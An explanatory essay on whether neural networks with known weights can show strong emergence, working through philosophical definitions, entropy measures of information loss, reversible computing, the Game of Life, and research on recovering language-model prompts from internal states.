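# Can Information Loss Be Shown in a Deterministic System with Known Weights?

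## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the weights, the network's design and the input can work out the output by arithmetic, given enough time. Philosophers use the term "strong emergence" for properties of a whole that nobody could deduce from its parts, even in principle. These two points suggest that a network with known weights cannot show strong emergence, even if it surprises the people who built it, unless information is lost in the process.

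Most of the difficulty comes from four claims that are easy to confuse: that the weights determine an outcome, that someone could deduce it, that someone could predict it in practice, and that the outcome preserves enough information to reconstruct where it came from.

### What a neural network computes

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the one before. A forward pass is one run through the layers from input to output, in an order the design fixes in advance.

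A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two middle neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the second computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is the first value minus twice the second. For the input (0, 0), both middle values are 0, so the output is 0. For (1, 0) or (0, 1), they are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For (1, 1), they are 2 and 1, so the output is 0. The network therefore computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, although neither middle neuron computes it alone.

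A large language model has billions of weights and a far more elaborate design, so nobody could work through its forward pass by hand, but each step is still an arithmetic operation with one result.

### Determined and deducible

A system is deterministic when its complete present state and its rules allow exactly one next state. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) explains that if nothing outside disturbs such a system, its initial condition and rules determine every later state of its parts. The exclusive-or network fits this description once its input is set. Whether a system is deterministic doesn't depend on whether anyone can work out what it will do.

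Supervenience is a relation between levels, and it also does not involve a reasoner. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when no two cases can differ in the higher-level properties without differing in the lower-level ones. Two networks with the same design and weights must compute the same function, so the function supervenes on the design and weights. The reverse does not hold, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling the two weights that lead into the first middle neuron of the little network and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output unchanged.

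A truth about a system is deducible in principle if an idealised reasoner, with no limit on time or memory, could derive it from a micro-description, meaning a complete statement of the system's parts, their states and the rules they follow. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls such a reasoner a "Laplacean superbeing", after the all-calculating intelligence that the mathematician Laplace described.

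Chalmers distinguishes two ways the lower level can fix the higher, and they differ in whether a being who knew only the lower level could deduce the higher. Where supervenience is logical, one cannot consistently describe the same base with a different higher level, so the higher level can be deduced from the base. Where it is merely natural, the link holds as a law of nature. Duplicating the base in our world would also duplicate the higher-level property, but the law that guarantees this is a further fact that the description of the base does not contain. A reasoner with only that description could not deduce the property, even though the base fixes it.

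### Strong and weak emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergent things in general as depending on their parts while having some autonomy from them. Philosophers disagree about what that autonomy consists of, and the version based on deducibility goes back to C. D. Broad.

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asked how far the differences among material objects, such as those between living and lifeless things or between oxygen and silver, are ultimate and irreducible. One of his examples was common salt. In the passage that *Emergence's Collapse Problem* quotes, Broad holds that "the most complete knowledge" of sodium and chlorine, each in isolation, and of each one's other compounds would not allow anyone to deduce the truth about salt. On his account, the base conditions determine the emergent property, but it cannot be deduced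 from them.

Broad's base is narrower than a full micro-description, since it consists of what the ingredients do alone and in other combinations, but his contrast between emergence and a view he called Mechanism is still useful for neural networks. He summed up Mechanism in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), the book that contains the chapter. In its extreme form, every particle obeys one elementary law however complicated its surroundings, one uniform law of composition connects the behaviour of groups with the behaviour of their members, and everything else follows in theory as a special case. Broad admired this hypothesis about matter but doubted that it was the whole truth about nature. The computation inside a neural network comes very close to it by construction, because engineers design each neuron to follow the same kind of rule wherever it sits and specify how the results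 of one layer feed the next.

Chalmers gave the definitions that most later discussion uses, and he repeated them with small changes in a 2006 chapter. Emergence is strong when the truths about a higher-level phenomenon are "not deducible even in principle" from the truths about the level below. It is weak when the higher-level truths are unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. His example of weak emergence without strong emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a pattern of five switched-on cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Few people would expect gliders from reading the rule for a single cell, but anyone who applies the rule for long enough will derive them.

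Whether something is "unexpected" depends on who is doing the expecting. Chalmers accordingly calls this kind of emergence a psychological property in *Thoughts on emergence*, a 1990 newsgroup post that he reprinted with the 2002 text. Bedau's definition is tighter and doesn't refer to surprise. He calls a state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. Strong emergence is a different kind of claim. Chalmers argues that if it occurs anywhere, the catalogue of fundamental laws is incomplete, and he thinks there is one clear case, consciousness.

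Some accounts distinguish weak from strong emergence by causal influence or by compatibility with physicalism, rather than by deducibility. Bedau criticises an account of strong emergence, taken from Timothy O'Connor, in which an emergent property acts directly "downward" on the parts, over and above what the parts do by their own activity. Bedau finds such a power logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic". Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, classes weak emergence as compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is at bottom physical, and strong emergence as incompatible with it.

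### The argument in five steps

On the definition by deducibility, the argument about neural networks runs as follows.

1. The observer knows every weight of the network.
2. Together with the input and the rules of the computation, the weights fix every outcome.
3. Whatever they fix in this way is deducible in principle.
4. Strong emergence requires that something is not deducible, even in principle.
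5. So a failure to predict the network shows only a lack of skill, and anyone who claims strong emergence must show that the system really loses information.

Parts of this argument are decades old. Chalmers's 1990 post lists four standard examples of emergence: the Game of Life, connectionist networks (an older name for neural networks), biological evolution, and an operating system that overloads at around 35 users. He says that in all four, the emergent properties can be deduced from the low-level ones, perhaps with great difficulty.

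*Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2018), by the mathematician Peter Gmeiner, comes closer to the argument as a whole. It examines a measure of how much a process's past reveals about its very distant future, which Ball, Diakonova and MacKay had proposed in 2010 to measure strong emergence. To judge whether the measure detects emergence, Gmeiner needs clear cases, and he sorts them with definitions from the philosophers Achim Stephan and Ansgar Beckermann. On these definitions, a property is weakly emergent if the system has only physical components, the property belongs to the whole and to no component or subset of components, and the microstructure determines it. Two stronger kinds add conditions. Synchronous emergence requires that the property be irreducible, so that no amount of knowledge about the components would be enough to deduce it. Diachronic emergence,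 which concerns development over time, requires that the property be new and that its appearance have been unpredictable in principle.

Gmeiner applies this to a trained network's ability to classify objects. He counts the ability as weakly emergent because no single neuron has it and it depends on the connections and their weights. He argues that it is not emergent in either stronger sense. It is not synchronously emergent, because someone who knows the microstructure can, at least in theory, explain it completely. It is not diachronically emergent, because one can calculate each weight change during training exactly and can estimate in theory when the network's error will fall below a given bound. Learning, he writes, is nothing more than the optimisation of a function of many variables. The exact calculation of weight changes supports only his conclusion about how the ability arises, since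 his conclusion about the finished ability rests on reducibility.

Gmeiner's treatment is a couple of paragraphs long, and it asserts without argument that knowing the microstructure gives a complete explanation. He also wrongly says that supervenience implies that two systems with different microstructures cannot share a macro-property, and he supports his claim about networks by saying that a change in the microstructure will change the ability to classify. The doubled and halved weights of the exclusive-or network are a counterexample to both statements. His conclusion still stands, because supervenience requires only that systems with the same microstructure have the same macro-properties. But the error obscures the fact that many different micro-states can lead to the same result, which is where information could be lost.

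Gmeiner does not use information loss in reasoning about networks. Step 5 is best read as a reconstruction, the conclusion that someone who accepts the first four steps would need to turn them into a test for strong emergence.

### Which steps are open to doubt

Step 4 is a definition, so the way to resist it is to prefer another definition. The causal definition makes the argument shorter. If arithmetic determines the value of every neuron, a downward influence has nothing left to change, and the argument need not address deducibility. Wilson uses a different definition. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, she holds that failures of deduction are not distinctive of strong emergence, because they also occur in phenomena that physicalists readily accept. If she is right, even a proof that some property of a network is not deducible would not show that the property is strongly emergent.

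Step 1 assumes access to the model's weights. The developer has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. But weights alone are not a micro-description, and step 2 implicitly adds the input and the rules. It is an empirical question how much the rules must cover in a system that people actually use, from the rounding of numbers to the random choice of the next word.

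Step 2 is hard to fault if "rules" covers everything the machine does. It would fail if there were basic laws of the kind Chalmers describes, which come into play only when the parts form certain high-level configurations, so that the ordinary low-level laws give the wrong answer there. In a network, such a law would show up as a neuron whose value differs from what multiplication and addition yield. The Brains Blog's *Two Types of Fundamentality* describes a toy world with a related gap. Black and white particles move on a board like pieces in checkers, and at the edges the black ones turn red and the white ones blue. Someone who knew all the laws for black and white particles, and every position up to that moment, could not predict what happens next, because those laws do not cover the new kinds of particle. The rules of arithmetic have no comparable gap, since they apply to any number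 that turns up in the calculation.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Strong emergence, in Chalmers's sense, is the view that the base determines the higher-level property but that no one could deduce the property from the base. Claiming that whatever the base determines can be deduced from it therefore rejects strong emergence everywhere, in brains as much as in computers, and makes no use of the fact that the weights are known. The argument needs a reason that applies specifically to networks.

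There is such a reason for outputs, because a forward pass is a derivation. Each line follows from earlier lines by arithmetic, and the last line is the output. Someone who runs (0, 1) through the exclusive-or network has therefore proved that the result is 1. The rules that determine the output are the same rules used to deduce it, so the supervenience is logical, and no extra law of nature is needed to connect the weights and input to the output. This also holds for a network with billions of weights, provided the computation ends.

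"Whatever they fix" covers more than single outputs, though. Some statements concern what a program would do over an unlimited run, and Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, argue for strong emergence from the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Other statements use words that never occur in the calculation. Deriving from a forward pass that a network understands a sentence, or feels anything, would require a further premise connecting arithmetic with understanding or feeling. In Gmeiner's example, an easier case of the same kind, the outputs follow from the weights, but "classifies correctly" follows only once somebody has said which labels are correct.

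Step 5 contains two claims, and neither follows from the earlier steps. Even if every outcome is deducible, a failure to predict need not reflect a lack of skill. Bedau insists that even a Laplacian supercalculator would have to simulate some systems step by step, only faster than we do. Berenstain reports in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Wilson is unconvinced this makes weak emergence more than a fact about knowledge, because Bedau's condition is compatible with a full reduction of the higher level to the lower. Both sides could agree that the difficulty may lie in the process, which is a much weaker claim than strong emergence.

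The demand for lost information is a new premise, since steps 1 to 4 do not mention information. Anyone who accepts those steps for every property of a network has already ruled out strong emergence there, and no demonstration of loss could change that. The demand is useful only if step 3 can fail because information has been lost. It also leaves open what kind of loss would count. When the exclusive-or network gives 1, the input could have been (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the output does not determine which. Information about the input has been lost, even though the result was deducible all along. If that loss is enough, two neurons in the middle of a toy network meet the test, and if it is not, a defender of step 5 has to say what kind of loss would be.

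## How information loss is measured in a deterministic system

Somebody can be certain of the exclusive-or network's output without knowing its input. Information theory, the mathematical study of messages and uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has one measure for how uncertain the output is to somebody who knows the input, and another for how uncertain the input is to somebody who knows the output. Researchers who write about information loss in deterministic systems mean uncertainty about the input, whereas the idea that lost information could make a system's behaviour impossible to deduce concerns uncertainty about the output.

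### Entropy in two directions

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a quantity before learning its value. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values. The base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent fair coins have 2 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, since nobody learns anything from tossing it.

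Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It equals the average of the entropies of Y given each value of X, weighted by the probability of that value.

Let X be the input to a deterministic system and Y the output. Each input allows only one output, so H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output given the input, is 0. This is true of a single neuron and of a language model with billions of weights, as long as X includes everything the computation depends on. The information loss is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the input given the output. It is 0 for an injective function, which never sends two different inputs to the same output, and positive for a function that merges inputs that can occur. If the two inputs of the exclusive-or network are independent fair bits, each output leaves two input pairs equally likely, so the information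 loss is 1 bit even though H(Y|X) is 0.

A short derivation gives an easy way to calculate the loss. Somebody who wants to know both X and Y can learn X first and then whatever is still missing about Y, or learn Y first and then whatever is still missing about X. The total is the same by either route, which gives the chain rule of entropy:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

In a deterministic system H(Y|X) is 0, so

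H(X|Y) = H(X) − H(Y).

Information loss is the entropy of the input minus the entropy of the output. Geiger (2014), in *Information Loss in Deterministic Systems*, starts from this difference and compares it with the water lost through leaking pipes between a well and a tap.

### A neuron with two inputs

One of the middle neurons in the exclusive-or network computes max(0, a + b − 1), if a and b stand for the two inputs. For inputs of 0 and 1 this is the logical operation AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a and b are independent fair bits, the four possible inputs are equally likely and together have an entropy of 2 bits. The output is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, so its entropy is

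H(Y) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.811 bits.

The neuron therefore loses 2 − 0.811 = 1.189 bits. Reasoning backwards from the output gives the same figure. An output of 1 identifies the input exactly, while an output of 0, which occurs three quarters of the time, leaves three equally likely inputs, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits.

The amount of information lost depends on what else the system retains. The sum a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the system keeps the sum, it loses only 0.5 of the inputs' 2 bits, because the inputs are ambiguous only when exactly one of them is 1. Keeping a copy of a and b alongside the neuron's output prevents any loss.

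| What remains of a and b | Its entropy, H(Y) | Information loss, H(X\|Y) | Uncertainty about the outcome, H(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.811 | 1.189 | 0 |
| exclusive-or of a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) and a copy of a and b | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Losses in this network also add up from layer to layer. The other middle neuron computes max(0, a + b), which for these inputs is just the sum. The middle layer therefore loses only 0.5 bits, even though one of its neurons alone loses 1.189 bits. The step from the middle layer to the output merges the cases where the sum is 0 and where it is 2, which loses another 0.5 bits. The total loss is 1 bit, which agrees with the direct calculation.

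Geiger and Kubin (2016) prove in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Memoryless Deterministic Systems* that losses always add up across stages. If a system turns X into Y and then Y into Z, the total loss H(X|Z) equals H(X|Y) + H(Y|Z). Neither term can be negative, so no later stage can undo an earlier loss. This is a form of the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. Anyone who has Y can compute Z, so Z cannot provide more information about X than Y does. A change made before the lossy stage can still help, for instance by saving a copy of the input that the lossy stage does not alter.

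### Why entropy is the measure of loss

Other measures are conceivable, such as the average number of inputs that share an output. The mathematicians Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, showed that three modest conditions rule out all the alternatives:

- If one process follows another, the loss of the whole is the sum of the two losses.
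- If a coin decides which of two processes runs, and the result records which one it was, the loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- A slight change in the probabilities changes the loss only slightly.

Any measure that meets these conditions equals H(X) − H(Y) multiplied by a constant, and the constant only sets the unit.

Baez and colleagues begin their proof with a process that sends every input X to the same output, and so loses all the information in X. They write this loss as I(X). Any process that turns X into Y can be followed by one that reduces Y to a single output. Together, the two processes reduce X to a single output, so their combined loss is I(X). By the first condition, this equals the loss from X to Y plus I(Y), so the loss from X to Y must be I(X) − I(Y). To show that I is entropy, they derive a rule for grouping outcomes from the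 second condition. Faddeev had already proved that, given continuity, only entropy and its multiples obey this rule.

The theorem covers deterministic processes. In a stochastic process, random noise can make the output more uncertain than the input, so that H(X) − H(Y) is negative even though an observer of the output still cannot recover the input. By the chain rule, the loss is H(X) − H(Y) + H(Y|X). *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) extends the characterisation to stochastic processes. The added term, H(Y|X), is zero when the process is deterministic.

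Baez and colleagues also give the example of a function with two possible inputs and only one output. If the inputs are equally likely, the function loses 1 bit. If one of them is certain to occur, the function loses nothing, because anyone who sees the output can infer the input. Merging inputs therefore loses information only when at least two of the merged inputs have a positive probability.

The same device can therefore lose all or very little of the information it receives, depending on the input. Geiger and Kubin consider a radio receiver that registers only signal strength. Sixteen equally likely signals have an entropy of 4 bits. If all sixteen have the same strength and differ only in timing, the receiver loses all 4 bits. If they come in four strengths, with four signals at each, it loses 2 bits.

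The extreme case is an observer who already knows the input. The five-step argument requires such an observer, because the weights determine an outcome only together with an input. For this observer, H(X) is 0, so no information can be lost. Bennett (2011) makes the corresponding point about computers in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*: when a deterministic computation reaches a state with several possible predecessors, someone who knows the initial state also knows which predecessor it came from. A network's information loss is positive only over a range of inputs it might receive, or for an observer who sees the output without the input.

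### Inputs that vary continuously

Subtracting entropies no longer works when the input can be any real number. Such a number generally takes infinitely many bits to specify, so H(X) and H(Y) may both be infinite. Geiger and Kubin instead round the input to a grid, calculate how much information about the rounded input is missing from the output, and then make the grid increasingly fine. The limit is again H(X|Y), which can be finite even when both entropies are infinite. For example, taking the absolute value of a number removes only its sign. If positive and negative values are equally likely at every distance from zero, the loss is exactly 1 bit, and anyone guessing the original number from the result will be right half the time.

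Other functions lose an infinite amount of information. Rounding every number down to the nearest whole number merges entire intervals and discards the infinitely many digits after the decimal point. For such functions, Geiger and Kubin define the relative loss as the fraction of the input's information that is lost as the grid becomes finer. Rounding to whole numbers has a relative loss of 100 percent. A system that receives N continuous numbers and passes on only M of them has a relative loss of (N − M)/N, even if the discarded numbers are closely correlated with the others.

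A large information loss, even one of 100 percent, is not evidence that anything important has disappeared. If the input is a string of zeros and ones with some electrical noise on top, suitable rounding can preserve much of the message while discarding an infinite amount of information about the noise. The measure weights every bit equally, so losing the sign of a number counts as much as losing its last binary digit. Geiger and Kubin regard this as a limitation and suggest weighting information by its relevance to the receiver.

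Their results also apply to max(0, x), which turns a neuron's total into zero if it is negative and leaves it unchanged if it is positive. Because the function merges all negative totals, the relative loss equals the probability that the total is negative. If the total is as likely to be negative as positive, the relative loss is one half and the absolute loss is infinite. But another neuron in the same layer may compute max(0, −x). Subtracting its value from max(0, x) gives back x, so the two neurons together lose nothing. Because a network can preserve information that one of its neurons loses, whether a trained language model merges different inputs has to be measured. The loss in an actual network is always finite, because computers store each number with a limited number of digits.

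### Erasing information and keeping it elsewhere

Step 5 of the argument requires that information is really lost, but in the physics of computing, whether it is lost depends on which parts of the system one can examine. Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, calls a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. Two examples are the AND operation and resetting a memory cell to 1 regardless of its previous value.

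One of Landauer's examples is a tiny computer with three binary cells, p, q and r. In each cycle it replaces both p and q with the old value of r, and replaces r with the AND of the old p and q. Eight possible starting states end up as only four. With all eight equally likely, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.811, a loss of 1.189 bits. The figure matches that of the neuron for a good reason: the machine preserves r and reduces p and q to their AND. (Landauer prints the drop in physical entropy as 1.18k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That is the number in bits, and the natural logarithms in his formula give 0.82k.)

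He also describes a way to avoid the loss. A device with three inputs can leave p and q unchanged and write their AND into r if r starts at 0, or the opposite value if r starts at 1. Every output then has exactly one possible input. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) identifies this device as what is now called the Toffoli gate.

Landauer doubted that anyone could build a useful computer entirely from logically reversible devices, because it would fill up with information about intermediate results. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) describes a machine that avoids this problem. The machine first runs the computation while recording every step, so that each state has only one possible predecessor. It then copies the output to blank storage. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, which erases the record and restores the input, so that only the input and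 output remain.

The reversible method works for any deterministic computation that finishes. It takes about twice as many steps and may need a lot of temporary storage, though Bennett shows how to reduce the storage by dividing a long computation into segments. The machine has to keep the input, because otherwise it could not reversibly compute a function that gives the same output for different inputs. A neural network run this way would have the same weights and produce exactly the same outputs, and no step would lose information. Whether a computation loses information therefore depends partly on how it is run.

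Landauer's principle states that a computer that erases information must release a minimum amount of heat into its surroundings, which Bennett puts at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the minimum heat for merging n equally likely states into m equally likely ones as kT ln(n/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Apart from the units, this is the information loss, log₂(n/m).

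Bennett attributes the heat to the reversible laws of motion that the computer and its environment together obey. These laws never merge two complete physical states, so when the memory loses entropy, the environment must gain at least as much. *Back to the Future* (2018) therefore calls the erasure of a bit "really just a convenient fiction". Some critics of the principle, whom Bennett answers, argue that a computer could perform irreversible operations without increasing the environment's entropy. Their disagreement is about heat, and Bennett has independent grounds for assuming that the underlying laws are reversible.

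If physical laws are reversible, the information in an erased bit has gone into the motions of countless molecules. Nobody could retrieve it in practice, but a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could work it out from the exact state of the computer and its surroundings. Reversible laws do not allow information to be lost from the complete physical state of any system, so "unrecoverable" must mean unrecoverable from some particular part of the world, such as the output or the computer's memory.

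### The Game of Life in reverse

The Game of Life can lose much of the information about its past, even though its rules are simple. A cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. Every pattern has exactly one successor, but many patterns have several possible predecessors, so the current pattern doesn't always determine the previous one.

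In Conway's Game of Life, the block is a two-by-two square of switched-on cells in an otherwise empty grid. Each of its cells has three neighbours that are on, so the block stays as it is. If any one of the four cells is switched off, the other three each have two neighbours that are on and survive, while the empty corner has three and turns on, so the block is complete again after one step. The block therefore has at least five predecessors, itself and four L-shaped patterns. Somebody who sees the block and considers these five equally likely is missing log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the previous step. On an unlimited grid there are infinitely many more possible predecessors, because a single switched-on cell far from the block vanishes at the next step.

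A pattern with no predecessor, which can occur only as a starting position, is called a Garden of Eden. According to *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022), Roger Banks discovered the first one for the Game of Life in 1971, a pattern of 33 by 9 cells with 226 switched on. *Cellular Automata* (2019) reviews theorems by Moore and Myhill, which show that a cellular automaton has a Garden of Eden exactly when it loses information by giving the same successor to patterns that differ in a finite number of cells. On a finite board, this follows from counting. The number of possible patterns is the same before and after a step, so if two patterns share a successor, some pattern must have no predecessor.

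Working backwards is also much harder than working forwards. Finding the next pattern only requires counting each cell's live neighbours. Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no single algorithm can decide, for every pattern that repeats regularly across the grid, whether it has a predecessor.

Someone who has the complete present state can still work out every later state step by step, however many pasts could have led to it. For example, someone who sees a block in an otherwise empty grid cannot tell whether it began as a block or as one of the L shapes, but can be sure that it will still be there after a million steps. Predictions become less certain only if the observer lacks part of the present state, such as when a shorter description has replaced it.

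## Whether language models lose their inputs

Many operations in a language model merge different inputs, but the model as a whole may still keep its inputs apart, just as max(0, x) and max(0, −x) together preserve a number that either could lose alone. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that with exact arithmetic, almost every model of the usual design gives each input its own internal state. Real computers round their numbers, which leaves fewer possible states than possible inputs, so some inputs must share a state.

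### What a model computes from a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The sequence of tokens a user supplies is the prompt. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A model of this kind first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers stored in a table of weights. Each layer then updates the list at every position. An operation called attention mixes in numbers from earlier positions, but never from later ones. The list at one position after a given layer is the state at that position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, a state has 4,096 numbers.

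After the last layer, the model uses the state at the last position to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Whether the prompt has been lost depends on which part of the model's computation one examines. The emitted token preserves very little of the prompt. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" can both lead to "Paris", and one token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,255 carries at most log₂ 128,255 ≈ 17 bits. But the embeddings at all positions identify the whole prompt if no two tokens have the same embedding, which anyone with the weights can check by comparing the rows of the embedding table.

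The last-token state (the state at the final position) is the doubtful case. It has the same size however long the prompt is, and it is the only state the model uses directly to score the next token.

### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues treat a model as a function from prompts to last-token states. They show that this function is injective with probability one if training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution and runs for a finite number of steps. The result also requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length.

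The proof depends on the model's parts being real-analytic functions, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. Addition, multiplication and the exponential function are real-analytic, and so is division where the divisor cannot be zero. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic. A standard transformer consists entirely of these operations, so its last-token state is a real-analytic function of its weights.

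Now take two different prompts, s and s′, and let the weights θ vary. Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of s. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide, that is, when they have the same state. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume, like isolated points on a line or a curve in a plane. For example, if a model had a single weight w and the two states were w² and w, the prompts would collide only at w = 0 and w = 1.

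To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last-token states. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the last-token state to the last token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they choose attention weights that copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore shares a last-token state only on a set of weights with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random starting weights fall outside it with probability one.

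The argument requires smooth functions. If the two states were max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), both would be 0 for every negative w, which is half the line. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore assume smooth alternatives to max(0, x), such as GELU.

Training could still move the weights into the collision set. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the model's error on the training text, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. This step could be a problem if it flattened a whole region of possible weights onto a set with no volume. The Jacobian determinant measures how the step changes small volumes, and it is also real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues find a point where it is not zero, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step may stretch or bend a small region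 but cannot flatten it. The weights therefore keep a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps, and the probability of a collision remains zero, whichever training examples the developer uses at each step.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token state at every layer and to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam. His proof does not cover training that clips large values or updates the weights at low precision, as many developers do.

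The theorem gives a probability for weights that arise in a certain way, so it does not prove that any particular model keeps different prompts distinct. If someone deliberately gave two tokens the same embedding, swapping one for the other would never change the state. More generally, von Strauss points out that a computer can store weights only on a finite grid. A finite set has measure zero, so the theorem could be true even if every model that anyone has run merged some prompts. We therefore need other evidence to determine whether actual models do so.

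### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code. They computed the last-token states in several models and compared every pair (about 5 billion). They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart after the last layer.

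They then tested prompts where collisions seemed more likely. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found no collisions, and report checking more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are too few to produce so many pairs.

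These searches make collisions among ordinary short texts look very unlikely, but they cover a tiny fraction of all prompts. Gemma has over 34 billion pairs of single-token prompts, and each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by the size of the vocabulary.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to work backwards from the states to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point:

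1. Take the recorded state at the first position, and run the model on one candidate token after another until a candidate reproduces it. That candidate is the first token.
2. Keep the first token, and try candidates for the second position until one reproduces the second recorded state.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the algorithm needs at most T|V| trials. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 Small therefore takes at most about a million trials, although there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

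In practice the search is much shorter, because SIPIT uses the model's gradients to decide which candidates to try first. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, some of them random strings, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the candidates in random order was just as accurate but took about 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an existing method that uses gradients to look for suitable prompts, recovered none.

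SIPIT needs the state at every position in some layer. It could not confirm the first token before guessing the second if it had only the last-token state. The theorem implies that only one prompt fits that state, and a reasoner with unlimited time could find it by trying all 10⁹⁴ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

The algorithm also needs the weights, because it has to run the model on each candidate. It tolerates errors in the recorded states if each error is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two competing candidates. Rounding can cause errors in the recorded states. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit number formats moved a small model's last-layer states by about 0.93 on average.

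Failing to recover a prompt is not evidence that the information is gone. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different method on GPT-2 Small. At each position, they adjust an artificial embedding until the model's state comes close to the recorded one, then look for a real token nearby. They recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly with 2,000 nearby tokens as candidates, and 97.5 percent of a smaller sample with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps.

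Most of the errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the stronger version of their method recovered 96 and SIPIT recovered all 100, so the states did contain the information about the four prompts that their method missed.

Some states have no prompt to recover. Researchers can steer a model by changing its states during a run. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses the injectivity theorem to argue that almost surely no real prompt would produce the altered states. They resemble Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life, which can occur only as starting patterns.

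### Why some prompts must share a state

The theorem assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer that stores each number in 16 bits can represent at most 2¹⁶ different values for that number. One of Llama's states consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states.

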